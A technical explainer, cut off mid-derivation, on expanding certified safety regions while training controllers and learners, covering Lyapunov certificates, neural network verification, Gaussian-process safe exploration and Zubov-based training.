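# Growing the scope of a guarantee gradually during training

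## What it means to grow a guarantee in stages

A guarantee about an AI system is a statement, backed by a proof or a statistical bound, that the system behaves acceptably under every condition in a stated set. Testing is weaker because it covers only the conditions that somebody tried. Guarantees are hard to get for neural networks, and even harder during training. One line of research starts with a guarantee that covers a narrow set of conditions, then alternates between improving the system and widening the set. The main examples are controllers for simple machines, image classifiers, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial, error and reward.

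The scope of a guarantee is the set of conditions under which it holds, and its form varies. For a controller that balances a pendulum, the scope is a region of states, made up of the angles and speeds from which the pendulum is sure to return upright. For a vehicle, it may be the number of time steps during which no collision can happen. For an image classifier, it is the set of all pictures that differ from a given picture by no more than a small amount per pixel. A reinforcement learner may also work behind a shield, a component that blocks actions not shown to be safe enough, and the set of actions the shield allows then grows.

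### Why not ask for everything at once

An untrained controller fails almost everywhere, and its failures make poor training material. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* with counterexample-guided training, which repeatedly searches for points that violate the required condition and trains on them. Without a good initial controller, training could not easily eliminate the counterexamples, so they accumulated and the run failed.

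Proofs are also easier on small sets. A program that reasons about a whole set of inputs computes limits on what the network can output, and those limits usually get looser as the set gets wider. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that loose limits may neither prove nor refute a property. Training a network against a loose limit would plausibly be difficult too, because much of the limit's value comes from slack in the calculation and gives little idea of how to change the network.

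*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a self-driving car, which cannot learn how it handles by trying random actions because those almost certainly end in a crash. Engineers need measurements of how the car behaves to certify a larger region, but they can take them only in places from which the car can recover, so what they can learn next depends on what they have already certified.

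### The general loop

Stripped of detail, the methods share a loop:

1. Start from an initial safe set, a small set of states or actions that someone has already shown to be safe.
2. Propose an expansion: a slightly larger region, a longer horizon, a bigger change to the input.
3. Retrain the system so that it copes with the expanded set, using new data if there are any.
4. Check whether the guarantee holds for the whole expanded set.
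5. If it does, accept the new system and the new scope. If it does not, revert to the previous system, or try a smaller step.

The initial safe set has to come from outside the training loop. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that an engineer can design a first controller from a rough physical model, on the grounds that most such models are accurate near the target state and less accurate farther away. That seems reasonable for a pendulum, but it is much less obvious where the first safe set would come from for a system that nobody can model even near its target state.

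Step 4 has to cover the old region as well as the states added around it. A state is safe only under a particular controller, so retraining can make a region unsafe even if the previous controller handled it safely. Reverting to the old controller works because its proof still holds, as long as the machine itself has not changed.

Not every method runs the full loop, and the methods differ most in when the guarantee holds. Berkenkamp and colleagues have a guarantee throughout training. Each stage has a current controller and region, and with high probability the controller brings the system back from anywhere in that region. They also collect every new measurement inside it. Li and colleagues train on a box of states and enlarge it as simulated trajectories reach farther out, but they prove nothing about the box while it grows. They then run a round of counterexample-guided training, and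 afterward prove the guarantee for the finished controller.

Whether a guarantee during training is better than one at the end depends on where the controller learns. A guarantee at the end is enough for a controller that learns entirely in simulation, where a crash does no damage. It is not enough on real hardware, because the dangerous period is the learning itself. If someone stops training halfway, a guarantee during training leaves a usable controller with a smaller certified region, while a guarantee at the end may leave a controller that works quite well but has no certificate.

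### Lyapunov functions and regions of attraction

For controllers, the certificate (the mathematical object whose checked properties imply the guarantee) is often a Lyapunov function. *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024), a set of MIT course notes, introduces the idea with a damped pendulum. Friction removes energy whenever the pendulum moves, so its energy never rises, and the pendulum must eventually come to rest. We can know this without solving the equations of motion.

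A Lyapunov function V serves as the energy for systems that have no convenient physical energy. It assigns each state a number that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls along every trajectory in the certified region. For a constant c, the level set of V contains all states where V is at most c, so raising c enlarges it. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system returns to its target. The aim is to find a large level set that provably lies inside the region of attraction.

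Berkenkamp and colleagues use a version for systems that move in discrete steps. Suppose the level set is bounded and the system's behaviour is continuous. If one step lowers V from every state in the level set except the target, every trajectory that starts in the set stays there and converges to the target.

A state in the level set has V at most c. Each step decreases V, so the state never leaves the level set. Since V keeps decreasing but cannot go below zero, it approaches some limit L. Suppose L were greater than zero. Then the state would stay in the set where V lies between L and c. That set is closed and bounded and does not contain the target, so the drop in V per step has a smallest value d > 0 there. After more than (c − L)/d steps, V would be below L, which is a contradiction. So L is zero, and since V is zero only at the target, the state converges to the target.

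The method is attractive because it draws a conclusion about unlimited time from a condition on a single step. This conclusion depends on V decreasing at every point, since trajectories could get stuck in even a small patch where it does not. The region must also be a level set. If someone checks the decrease on a box instead, the state may leave through a side of the box while V is still falling, and enter states that nobody checked.

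### One example in full

Take a system whose state is a single number x, with the target at x = 0 and the dynamics

dx/dt = −x + x³ + u, with |u| ≤ 1.

Here u is the thrust, which the controller chooses between −1 and 1. Close to the target, the term −x pulls the state back. Farther out, x³ dominates and pushes it away. Tedrake works through this system without thrust. With thrust, a controller can bring the state back from farther out, so the guarantee can grow to cover more starting states.

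Let V = x² and let the controller be u = −kx, where k is a gain that training can adjust. Then

dV/dt = 2x · dx/dt = −2x²(1 + k − x²).

This is negative whenever x is not zero and x² is below 1 + k. So the certified region is |x| < √(1 + k), provided the motor can deliver the thrust k|x| everywhere in it.

| Gain k | V falls wherever V is below | Certified distance from target | Thrust at the edge |
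|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.30 | 1.14 | 0.34 |
| 0.75 | 1.75 | 1.32 | 0.99 |

Each row shows one pass through the loop, with a new gain, a new check and a larger region. A gain of k = −0.2 would have shrunk the region to 0.89, and the change should then have been reverted. A gain of k = 2 is riskier because the formula gives 1.73, but at that distance the controller would need a thrust of about 3.5, which is more than the motor can produce. A checker that left out the motor limit would therefore accept a false certificate.

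The motor's maximum thrust limits how far the guarantee can grow. At full inward thrust and positive x, the dynamics are dx/dt = x³ − x − 1, which is negative only up to about x = 1.325. Beyond that point the state moves outward even at full thrust, so no controller can bring it back. The region certified with a gain of 0.75 already includes nearly all the states from which recovery is possible.

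The region at k = 0 stopped at 1.00 for a different reason. Without thrust, any state beyond 1 runs away, so no proof could have certified a larger region for this controller. A different controller could have achieved a larger region on the same system.

Sometimes, though, a system returns to its target from more states than the proof covers. Tedrake considers the same system without thrust, with dynamics −x + αx³, where the strength of the outward push, α, is known only to lie between 3/4 and 3/2. The proof has to cover the worst value, so it certifies states only up to a distance of √(2/3), or about 0.82, from the target. If α is in fact 1, all states closer than 1 return. If measurements show that α is at most 1.1, the certified distance rises to 0.95 with no change to the controller or the machine. The choice of certificate can also limit the proof. Tedrake notes that some stable systems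 with polynomial dynamics have no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree, so a search among polynomials cannot find a certificate for them.

When growth stalls, simulating trajectories from just outside the region can help identify which of these limits is responsible. If any trajectory diverges, the controller or the system has reached its limit. If they all return, the proof probably needs work.

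### Proofs for a limited time

A finite-horizon reachability proof starts from a set of initial states and, without using a Lyapunov function, computes a set that contains every state the system could reach after one step, then after two, and so on up to some step N. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for N steps. N is called the verified horizon, and the proof does not cover any step after it.

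If the same system starts at x = 1.001 with zero thrust, the state drifts to about 1.06 after two units of time. When any state beyond 1.1 counts as unsafe, a proof of safety for two units would be correct, yet the state goes to infinity a little after three units. No Lyapunov argument could have certified that starting point, because it lies just outside the region of attraction.

Finite-horizon proofs still suit tasks that end and tasks with no single target state to return to. Their main weakness is that the computed sets tend to loosen with every step. One can also combine the two kinds of proof. If a finite-horizon proof shows that every trajectory ends inside a certified level set, the Lyapunov argument applies from then on, and the guarantee has no time limit.

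### How a program checks every point

For V = x² and a linear controller, the check takes one line of algebra. A neural network has no such convenient formula, so a verifier does the check. This is a program that tries to prove that a property holds at every point of a set, not just at sampled points. A sound verifier never declares a false property proved, but it may fail to prove a true one. In a staged method, a missed proof only slows the expansion, whereas a false proof lets an unsafe expansion through.

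A very small network is enough to show how verifiers work. Let the input x lie between −1 and 1, and let the network compute

a = max(0, x + 1), b = max(0, x), y = a − b.

Suppose y is a motor command that must never exceed 1.5. Bound propagation carries limits through the network layer by layer. The limits on x imply that a lies between 0 and 2 and b between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2 − 0 = 2. This bound is above 1.5, so it does not prove the property, even though the true maximum of y is 1. The bound is too high because it combines a = 2, which occurs only at x = 1, with b = 0, which occurs only when x is 0 or less.

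Branch and bound removes the slack by splitting the input set. For x between −1 and 0, a is at most 1 and b is exactly 0, so y is at most 1 and this half is done. For x between 0 and 1, the limit is still 2, so the verifier splits again at 0.5. On the lower piece a is at most 1.5 and b is at least 0, and on the upper piece a is at most 2 and b is at least 0.5, so y is at most 1.5 on both. This completes the proof with three pieces. If the requirement had been 0.9, splitting could not have proved it, and the verifier would eventually have tried a point such as x = 0.5, where y = 1, and returned it as a counterexample.

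Better verifiers keep track of how each quantity depends on the input. For x between 0 and 1, the two hidden values are x + 1 and x, and subtracting the second from the first gives y = 1 exactly, without a second split. The strongest current tools build on this linear form of bound propagation. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. Splitting still takes a lot of computation, and in the worst case the number of pieces grows exponentially with the size of the network.

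To check a Lyapunov condition with such a tool, one can merge the controller, the system's dynamics and the certificate into a single larger network and verify a property of its output. One set of benchmark problems in the competition uses this approach for control tasks with two to six state dimensions. This is more demanding than the usual check, which covers small changes to a single image, because the property has to hold over the entire bounded state space.

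A verifier can wrongly report that a property is proved, because a sound method can still have an unsound implementation. Ladner and colleagues count each tool's incorrect results, including missing counterexamples. The counts range from 1 for α,β-CROWN, which solved 3,164 problems in the main track, to 955 for Agate, an unfinished newcomer. NeuralSAT had 94. To discourage errors, the organisers award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for an incorrect one. Some benchmark problems, such as networks built from logic puzzles with known answers, exist only to catch faulty verifiers.

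Many verifiers model a network as a function on real numbers, while the deployed network runs in finite-precision arithmetic and rounds at every operation. Debugging cannot remove this mismatch. Near the boundary of a property the two can disagree, and the competition now has a separate category for counterexamples that hold only to within a tolerance of 0.0001. Proving a slightly stricter property than the one needed is a sensible precaution. In the longer term, the organisers want verifiers to output proofs that a simpler program could check.

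### Before neural networks

Control engineers were growing certified regions long before anyone did so for neural controllers. Their main tool was sum-of-squares programming, which *Structured semidefinite programs and semialgebraic geometry methods in robustness and optimization* (Parrilo, 2000) helped to develop. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares is never negative, and a computer can search for such a sum efficiently. In the example above, we can show that V falls wherever x² is at most ρ by adding 2x²(x² − ρ) to −dV/dt. The added term is never positive inside the region, and the total is 2(1 + k − ρ)x². For any ρ below 1 + k, this is a positive constant times a square, so −dV/dt must be positive throughout the region, except at the target. For a fixed V, Tedrake suggests solving the problem for one value of ρ after another until it fails.

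Other versions let V change too. The "expanding interior" procedure, which *Distributed Barrier Certificates for Safe Operation of Inverter-Based Microgrids* (2019) applies to electricity networks, starts from a certified region and fits the largest possible set of a fixed shape, such as an ellipse, inside it. It then searches for a new Lyapunov function whose region contains that set with as much room to spare as possible. These two steps repeat until the gain is small. On a standard two-dimensional test system, *Global stability of vehicle-with-driver dynamics via Sum-of-Squares programming* (2025) reports a final region whose edge nearly matches the true boundary.

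Tedrake (2009), in *LQR-Trees*, grew coverage by adding controllers. The algorithm starts with one controller at the goal and a certified region around it. It picks a random state that no region covers, plans a trajectory from there to the existing tree, and designs a controller to follow that trajectory. A sum-of-squares program estimates the funnel around the trajectory, which *Invariant Funnels around Trajectories using Sum-of-Squares Programming* (2010) defines as a set of starting states that are sure to enter a goal region at a particular time. If each funnel ends inside the next, and the last one ends in the region around the goal, then a state that starts in any of them is sure to reach that region. The algorithm stops when random sampling no longer finds reachable states outside the tree. Tedrake studied it on a pendulum with limited torque and approximated the pendulum's dynamics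 by polynomials, but the regions are strictly verified only for systems that are polynomial. Funnels are still used to plan robot motion, and according to *Computing Invariant Reachable Sets through Sum-of-Squares Programming* (2026), computing them remains the bottleneck.

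## A pendulum that learns without leaving its safe region

Sum-of-squares programs and funnels require the system's equations of motion. If those equations are slightly wrong, the certified region may include states from which the real machine falls over. In *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems*, Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016) addressed this by measuring the system as they went, always from inside the region they had already certified. They kept the controller fixed, so only the certificate improved. A year later, Berkenkamp and colleagues let the controller change as well, which gave them a guarantee for a neural network during training.

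### Modelling the error with a Gaussian process

The 2017 method writes the next state as

x(t+1) = h(x(t), u(t)) + g(x(t), u(t)),

where x is the state, u is the action, h is the engineer's model and g is everything that model gets wrong. It learns g with a Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over functions. The engineer chooses a kernel k(z, z′), which sets how strongly the values of g at two inputs z and z′ should correlate. An input here is a state together with an action. After some measurements, the GP gives each input a mean μ and a standard deviation σ:

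μ(z) = kₙ(z)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − kₙ(z)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ kₙ(z)

The vector y holds the measured errors, the matrix K holds the kernel values between all pairs of measured inputs, and the vector kₙ(z) holds the kernel values between z and each measured input. The noise has variance s².

A single measurement illustrates this behaviour. Let k(z, z) = 1, s² = 0.01, and the measured error be 0.5. At the measured input, the mean becomes 0.495 and the standard deviation 0.10. At an input whose correlation with the measured one is 0.6, the mean is 0.30 but the standard deviation is still 0.80. Far away, the mean and standard deviation keep their prior values of 0 and 1. Data therefore help mostly near the measured inputs, so a certified region can only expand gradually.

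The theory needs a multiplier β wide enough that the true dynamics lie within βσ of the mean, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all states, all actions and all stages of learning at once. Berkenkamp and colleagues use

βₙ = B + 4s √(γₙ + 1 + ln(1/δ)).

Here γₙ is the most information that n measurements could give about g. For common kernels it grows more slowly than n, so the intervals still shrink as data accumulate. B is an upper limit on the norm of g in the kernel's function space (its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS). Informally, B limits how large and how rough the error can be.

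An engineer has to supply B, and it is hard to see how they would get a trustworthy value. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) relies on a similar bound and points out that overestimating it preserves safety but slows exploration. Underestimating it is worse, because the intervals become too narrow and the algorithm has no step to detect this.

### Checking a grid instead of every state

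To certify a level set of the Lyapunov function V, one must show that V falls in one step from every state in the set. The GP gives an upper limit on V at the next state,

U(x, u) = V(predicted next state) + L_V βσ,

where L_V is the Lipschitz constant of V, the most that V can change per unit of change in the state. A computer can evaluate U only at finitely many points, so Berkenkamp and colleagues lay a grid over the state space such that every state is within a distance τ of a grid point. Their Theorem 2 says that V falls throughout the level set, with probability at least 1 − δ, if every grid point in it satisfies

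U(x, π(x)) < V(x) − Lτ, with L = L_V L_f (L_π + 1) + L_V.

The policy π is the controller, and L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the policy.

The margin Lτ covers the states between grid points. Such a state differs from its nearest grid point by at most τ, and the policy's action there differs by at most L_π τ, so the input to the dynamics differs by at most (L_π + 1)τ. The dynamics can magnify this difference by up to L_f, and V can magnify the result by up to L_V. The last term, L_V τ, accounts for the difference in V(x) between the two points.

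If L_V = 1, L_f = 1.1 and L_π = 2, then L = 4.3, and τ = 0.01 gives a margin of 0.043. If V is 0.40 at some grid point, the predicted value after one step is 0.30 and the uncertainty term is 0.08, then U = 0.38. This is above the limit of 0.40 − 0.043 = 0.357, so the check fails. A nearby measurement that halves the uncertainty would lower U to 0.34, and the point would pass. Refining the grid to τ = 0.004 would also work, because it would raise the limit to 0.383. More data and a finer grid can therefore partly substitute for each other, although the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions.

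Very close to the target, the condition fails for any grid spacing because V is smaller than the margin and cannot drop below zero. The proof in that area has to rely on the initial safe set, where the theory assumes that the initial controller works. Strictly speaking, this assumption covers only the initial controller's actions.

The 2016 version works in continuous time, where the check is a little simpler. The rate of change of V is linear in g, so it is also a GP, and Berkenkamp and colleagues test whether its upper limit is below −Lτ at each grid point.

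### The learning loop

Each round of the 2017 algorithm has five steps:

1. Retrain the policy by gradient descent. The training cost combines the expected long-run cost of control with a penalty based on the worst-case change in V.
2. Find the largest c for which every grid point in the level set V ≤ c passes the check.
3. Collect all pairs of a state in that level set and an action for which U ≤ c.
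4. Choose the pair with the widest confidence interval, drive the system to that state under the current policy, and take the action.
5. Add the measured result to the GP.

The condition in step 3 is looser than the one in step 2. An exploratory action may raise V as long as the next state stays in the level set even in the worst case, because the policy can bring the system back from anywhere in that set. This lets the system try actions that the policy would not take. In practice, Berkenkamp and colleagues keep these actions fairly close to the policy's choice, since measurements of very different actions rarely help to enlarge the region. In their one-dimensional illustration, the algorithm reached the largest safe set after 30 measurements.

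### What the exploration theorem proves

Theorem 4 makes three statements, which hold together with probability at least 1 − δ:

- The certified level set always lies inside the true region of attraction of the current policy.
- No measurement that the algorithm permits takes the system out of that region.
- After a finite number of measurements, the algorithm has found at least as many safe state-action pairs as an oracle with accuracy ε, and it never includes a pair that a perfectly accurate oracle would leave out.

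The oracle is a hypothetical method that starts from the same initial safe set. For any pair it can safely try, it learns the next value of V to within ε. It then uses the Lipschitz constants to extend this to neighbouring pairs, picks the best possible policy, and repeats until its set stops growing. Matching the oracle therefore means finding as much of the region of attraction as any equally cautious method could certify with the same Lyapunov function, which may not be the whole region.

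The number of measurements n must be large enough that n/(βₙ²γₙ) exceeds a constant times the number of pairs the oracle can reach, divided by ε². Halving ε quadruples this threshold, and the required n more than quadruples because βₙ and γₙ increase with n.

The theorem rests on a long list of assumptions:

- The dynamics are deterministic, and sensors read the full state with well-behaved noise.
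- The model, its error and the policy are all Lipschitz continuous, with known constants.
- The error g has an RKHS norm of at most B for the chosen kernel.
- Someone supplies a Lyapunov function with no flat spots away from the target.
- An initial policy stabilises some small region.
- The system can get to any state in the level set that the algorithm selects.
- At every stage, the algorithm can find the policy with the largest certifiable level set.

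Safety does not depend on the last two, but the exploration result depends on all of them. Safety also does not require a GP, only a statistical model with valid confidence intervals. Finding the best policy is intractable in general, so the practical algorithm trains a policy by gradient descent and then computes the region it can certify. It also tests new grid points directly with the GP, whereas the theoretical version extends the safe set in small Lipschitz steps. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that this gives up the exploration guarantee. The practical algorithm might stop growing the region well short of the oracle, but the regions it certifies are still valid if the confidence intervals are.

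### The pendulum experiments

The simulated pendulum that Berkenkamp and colleagues used in 2016 had a mass of 0.15 kg, a length of 0.5 m, and a motor too weak to recover from angles beyond 30 degrees. Their prior model was linear, ignored friction and put the mass at 0.10 kg. It predicted that a motor just strong enough to hold the simulated pendulum at 30 degrees could hold it at about 43, so the region certified from the prior model alone included states from which the pendulum falls. They started their algorithm with angles of up to 5 degrees and speeds of up to 10 degrees per second. After 100 measurements, its estimate of the safe region was still inside the true one. The estimate stopped somewhat short of the edge, partly because of the grid margin, and a grid spacing finer than their τ of 0.002 would have enlarged it.

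The 2017 experiment also simulated a pendulum with limited torque, and its prior model again had too low a mass and no friction. The policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each. For V, Berkenkamp and colleagues used the policy's estimated long-run cost, a natural candidate because it normally falls from one state to the next. The long-run cost at a state is the immediate cost plus the long-run cost at the next state, so it falls whenever the immediate cost is positive. Discounting future costs, as they did, can stop it from falling, but the grid check would then reject any states where that happens.

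The initial policy was optimal for the wrong model and stabilised only a small region. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown and lay inside the new policy's true region of attraction. Control had improved drastically, and the pendulum never fell during learning. This shows that the loop can work, but one simulated pendulum with two state dimensions is weak evidence that it would work on larger systems.

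### Confidence per state and joint confidence

Neither experiment used the interval widths that the theorems require. With δ = 0.05, and even with γₙ as low as 1, the 2016 formula gives a multiplier above 360 after 100 measurements. Berkenkamp and colleagues used 2. The 2017 formula grows much more slowly, but they still found it too conservative and fixed β at 2. They note that this makes the decrease of V highly probable at each state separately, but not at all states jointly.

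The Lyapunov argument needs a joint bound, one that holds at all states at once, because V has to fall everywhere in the level set. If the GP describes the error correctly, the true value at any given state exceeds the mean by more than two standard deviations with probability 2.3%. If a region had 20 patches that varied independently and each only just passed the check, the chance that at least one violated the condition would be 1 − 0.977²⁰, or about 37%. The chance should be much lower in real regions, because most states pass by a comfortable margin and errors at neighbouring states tend to be correlated. But the paper gives no joint figure for the pendulum, so the certificate in the experiment is weaker than the one in Theorem 2.

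Joint confidence may be achievable. Dividing a 5% risk across 10,000 grid points and 50 model updates leaves a risk of one in ten million for each check, which requires a multiplier of about 5.2. Every interval would then be 2.6 times as wide as in the experiment, and the safe region would grow more slowly. The calculation also assumes that the GP's probabilities are correct, whereas the theorem relies only on the bound B.

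### Earlier safe-set methods

The idea of measuring at the most uncertain point of a safe set came from safe Bayesian optimisation. Its best-known algorithm is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues published in 2015. SafeOpt tunes parameters, such as controller gains, and tries only settings that its GP predicts to be safe with high probability. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause used this approach on a quadrotor. However, the approach produces a controller for one task, and someone has to reset the machine between trials.

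In 2016 Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause adapted the idea to finite Markov decision processes (MDPs), which model states, actions and the probabilities that actions lead to new states. A robot cannot jump straight to the safe state it will measure next, so their algorithm, SafeMDP, adds a state to the safe set only if the robot can get there and back through other safe states. A successor, GoOSE, focuses exploration on states that matter for reaching a goal.

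These methods learn a safety value that the robot can measure directly, such as the slope of the ground. No sensor can measure whether a pendulum will eventually return upright, which also depends on the policy. The one-step Lyapunov condition avoids this problem because it concerns where the next step leads, which can be measured.

### Why growth stalls

Berkenkamp and colleagues noted in 2016 that the system may be unable to reach the most informative state from inside its safe region, so the algorithm has to settle for the most informative state it can reach. If all the reachable measurements are uninformative, the region stops growing, even though there may be many safe states beyond it.

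Safe behaviours can also form disconnected groups. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, explain that a learner restricted to safe policies cannot discover a group of safe policies if every route to it passes through possibly unsafe ones. They therefore guarantee finding only policies connected to the initial safe ones. Brogat-Motte and colleagues saw a milder form of this in their experiments, where controls with a safety probability close to the required threshold acted as bottlenecks. Certifying these controls takes very precise estimates, so exploration slows down there and may stop altogether, although more data can eventually open the bottleneck.

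A badly shaped Lyapunov function causes a different sort of stall. The certified region has to be a level set, so a single state where V does not fall blocks growth in all directions. Suppose V = x² + y² and the condition fails at one point, 1 unit from the target. The certified disc then stops at radius 1, even if the system would recover from 3 units away on the other side. More dimensions make the mismatch worse. The largest disc inside a square covers 79% of its area, but the largest ball inside a six-dimensional cube covers only 8% of its volume.

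Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, responded by learning the shape of the Lyapunov function. They define V(x) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x), where φ is a neural network in which each layer maps only zero to zero. V is then zero at the target and positive elsewhere, whatever the weights are. They train the network to classify sampled states as inside or outside the region of attraction, so that one of V's level sets comes to match the region's boundary. The construction does not guarantee that V decreases along trajectories, so they still have to check this on a grid with a Lipschitz margin. They tested the method on a simulated pendulum with a fixed policy. Later methods train the controller and the Lyapunov function together.

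### Exploring without resets

Theorem 4 assumes that the system can reach any state the algorithm selects. But steering precisely to a state requires an accurate model, which the algorithm is supposed to learn. Prajapat and colleagues remove this assumption and the need for resets. At each planning step, their agent looks for a policy that satisfies the constraints and ends in a known safe set under every model still compatible with the data. Under at least one of those models, the policy must also pass through a state where the uncertainty is high.

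The attempt is useful whether or not the real system reaches that state. If the trajectory follows the prediction, the agent gets the measurement it planned. If it deviates far enough, the model must have been inaccurate somewhere along the way, and the agent has collected data there.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent respects the constraints at all times and finishes exploring after a finite number of rounds. By then it has learned enough to use essentially every connected policy that is safe with a margin of ε. This margin has a lower limit proportional to the noise. The proof assumes that the agent can move between any two states in its known safe set under every plausible model, which seems a strong requirement for some machines.

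The method plans over a limited number of steps and ends each plan in a safe set, so it does not need to check a Lyapunov condition on a grid over the whole region. This probably helps explain why the test systems could be larger. Prajapat and colleagues simulated a drone with six state dimensions and a racing car with four, each with two control inputs and ten random seeds. Their algorithm, SageDynX, explores only where better knowledge could improve performance. Its accumulated tracking error, relative to an agent that knew the true dynamics, was about a tenth that of two alternatives. One did no learning, and the other explored for the first 500 steps (drone) or 1,000 steps (car) before starting the task. Computing a control sequence for the car took about 32 milliseconds, fast enough for real-time use.

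### Random transitions

The theory used for the pendulum assumes deterministic dynamics, but a rover on sand may slip sideways. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends GoOSE to this case. The method assumes known slip probabilities and unknown terrain safety. A state joins the safe set only if the robot can approach it with an action whose possible outcomes are all safe and can return afterward despite further slips.

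The experiments tested the method on a simulated robot in eight environments with hazards such as craters. In the grid version, the robot made the intended move with probability 0.35 and otherwise slid diagonally. In the continuous version, the noise was Gaussian. The baseline was GoOSE with an added safety check before each move.

| Setting | Method | Reached goal | Violated safety |
|---|---|---|---|
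| Grid, 80 trials | Baseline | 35% | 65% |
| Grid, 80 trials | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 100% | 0% |
| Continuous, 425 trials | Baseline | 41.8% | 49.8% |
| Continuous, 425 trials | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70.4% | 6.8% |
| Continuous, 425 trials | Baseline, falling β | 48.2% | 51.3% |
| Continuous, 425 trials | Safe Stochastic Explorer, falling β | 88.5% | 9.9% |

The grid result is impressive, but zero violations in 80 trials is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 3.7%. The continuous version drops the safe-return requirement, and Shinde and colleagues attribute its violations mainly to poorly chosen GP parameters.

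In the rows with falling β, the algorithm multiplied β by 0.99 whenever the robot found no new state to explore, down to a minimum of 1.45. More robots reached the goal, but more also violated safety. The safe set grew because the smaller β lowered the standard of proof, and a reader who saw only the larger set could easily mistake this for learning.

Brogat-Motte and colleagues go further and assume that the random dynamics are unknown. Their algorithm grows a set of safe controls, where each control is a short programme of accelerations, and every trajectory must end where a reset is possible. They ran 1,000 iterations on a simulated vehicle moving in a plane, which took under 32 minutes on standard hardware, and estimated the probabilities from 200 simulated paths. The theory requires far more data. For sufficiently smooth dynamics, the number of trajectories per control should grow with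 the cube of the number of iterations, which for 1,000 iterations is on the order of a billion, up to constants.

Under their definition of safety, a control counts as safe with ε = 0.1 if, at each moment, the system has at least a 90% probability of being in the safe region. The probability that it stays there for the whole trajectory can be lower, because different runs may leave at different times. This difference is much like the one between per-state and joint confidence.

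### Faster Gaussian processes

Exact GP calculations take time proportional to the cube of the number of measurements. This hardly matters for the pendulum experiment's 50 measurements, but 5,000 would take about a million times as much computation. Many faster approximations exist, but *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (Jagdt, Menn and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the earlier ones came with an error bound that holds at all inputs at once, so they could not support this kind of safety proof.

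Jagdt and colleagues replace the kernel with a fixed set of M sine and cosine functions whose frequencies lie on a regular grid. Learning g then reduces to linear regression with M coefficients, and the matrix to invert has M rows however many measurements there are. Their bound is

|g(z) − μ(z)| ≤ |g(z) − Pg(z)| + βσ(z),

where Pg is the part of g that the chosen frequencies can represent. It holds jointly for all inputs and all numbers of measurements, with probability at least 1 − δ. The first term on the right is the price of leaving out the other frequencies, which also widens β slightly. In their tests of safe exploration, the approximation explored about as well as an exact GP and was faster on large data sets. The frequency grid needs an axis for every state and input dimension, though, so the method is likely to help more with long training runs than with complicated machines.

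## Training a controller while its training region expands

When engineers know the equations of motion, they can train a controller entirely in simulation and certify it afterward. This lets Li and colleagues train a neural controller and a neural Lyapunov function together on a box of states that they expand during training without any proof.

### How a fixed box limits the region

Most earlier methods choose a box before training and require the Lyapunov condition to hold inside it. The certified region then cannot extend past the box, however good the controller is. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses fixed boxes of this kind. For the cartpole, a cart that balances a pole, the box runs from −1 to 1 in each of the four state dimensions, so the certified region's volume cannot exceed 2⁴ = 16. Li and colleagues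 eventually reached a volume of 306. For a pendulum with a strong motor, Shi and colleagues certify 505 of the fixed box's area of 576, so the region has little room left to grow.

Starting with a huge box doesn't work well either. The final cartpole region fills less than 1% of the final training box, and the region of a barely trained controller would presumably fill far less. The controller would then fail to recover from nearly all random training states. An engineer could search for an intermediate size, but would have to repeat the search for every new system.

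### What Zubov's equation adds

The ordinary Lyapunov condition is an inequality: V must fall along trajectories. Many functions satisfy it, and the region that one of them certifies may stop well short of the true boundary without any sign of how much is missing. Zubov's theorem replaces the inequality with an equation. Suppose the system follows dx/dt = f(x), with the target at zero, and a function W on a set A satisfies three conditions:

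- W is 0 at the target and between 0 and 1 elsewhere in A.
- W approaches 1 at the boundary of A, or as x goes to infinity.
- ∇W(x) · f(x) = −Ψ(x)(1 − W(x)) throughout A, where Ψ is positive away from the target.

Then A is exactly the region of attraction. Li and colleagues use a version with an explicit solution,

W(x) = tanh(a ∫₀^∞ ‖φ(t, x)‖ᵖ dt),

where φ(t, x) is the state at time t after a start at x, and a and p are positive constants. The integral adds up the distance from the target over the whole trajectory. It is small for a state that returns quickly. For a state that never returns it is infinite, which gives W = 1.

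For example, the one-dimensional system dx/dt = −x + x³ has the region of attraction |x| < 1. With a = 1 and p = 2, the integral is −½ ln(1 − x²), and W simplifies to x²/(2 − x²), which is 0.14 at x = 0.5, 0.68 at x = 0.9 and 1 at the edge of the region. The functions x² and 5x² are also valid Lyapunov functions, but x² equals 1 at the edge and 5x² equals 5, so you can't locate the edge from the value alone. W always equals 1 there, so even a half-trained approximation of W gives a rough idea of how far the region extends.

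Li and colleagues squash the output of their Lyapunov network between 0 and 1, and use the level set V ≤ c, with c just below 1, as a running estimate of the region. In the example, c = 0.95 gives a set that reaches x = 0.987.

Training the network toward W would normally require simulating every trajectory until it converges, which is slow because some take much longer than others. A shortcut is to simulate for a short time T and use the network's own value for the rest:

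W(x) = tanh(a ∫₀ᵀ ‖φ(t, x)‖ᵖ dt + tanh⁻¹ W(φ(T, x))).

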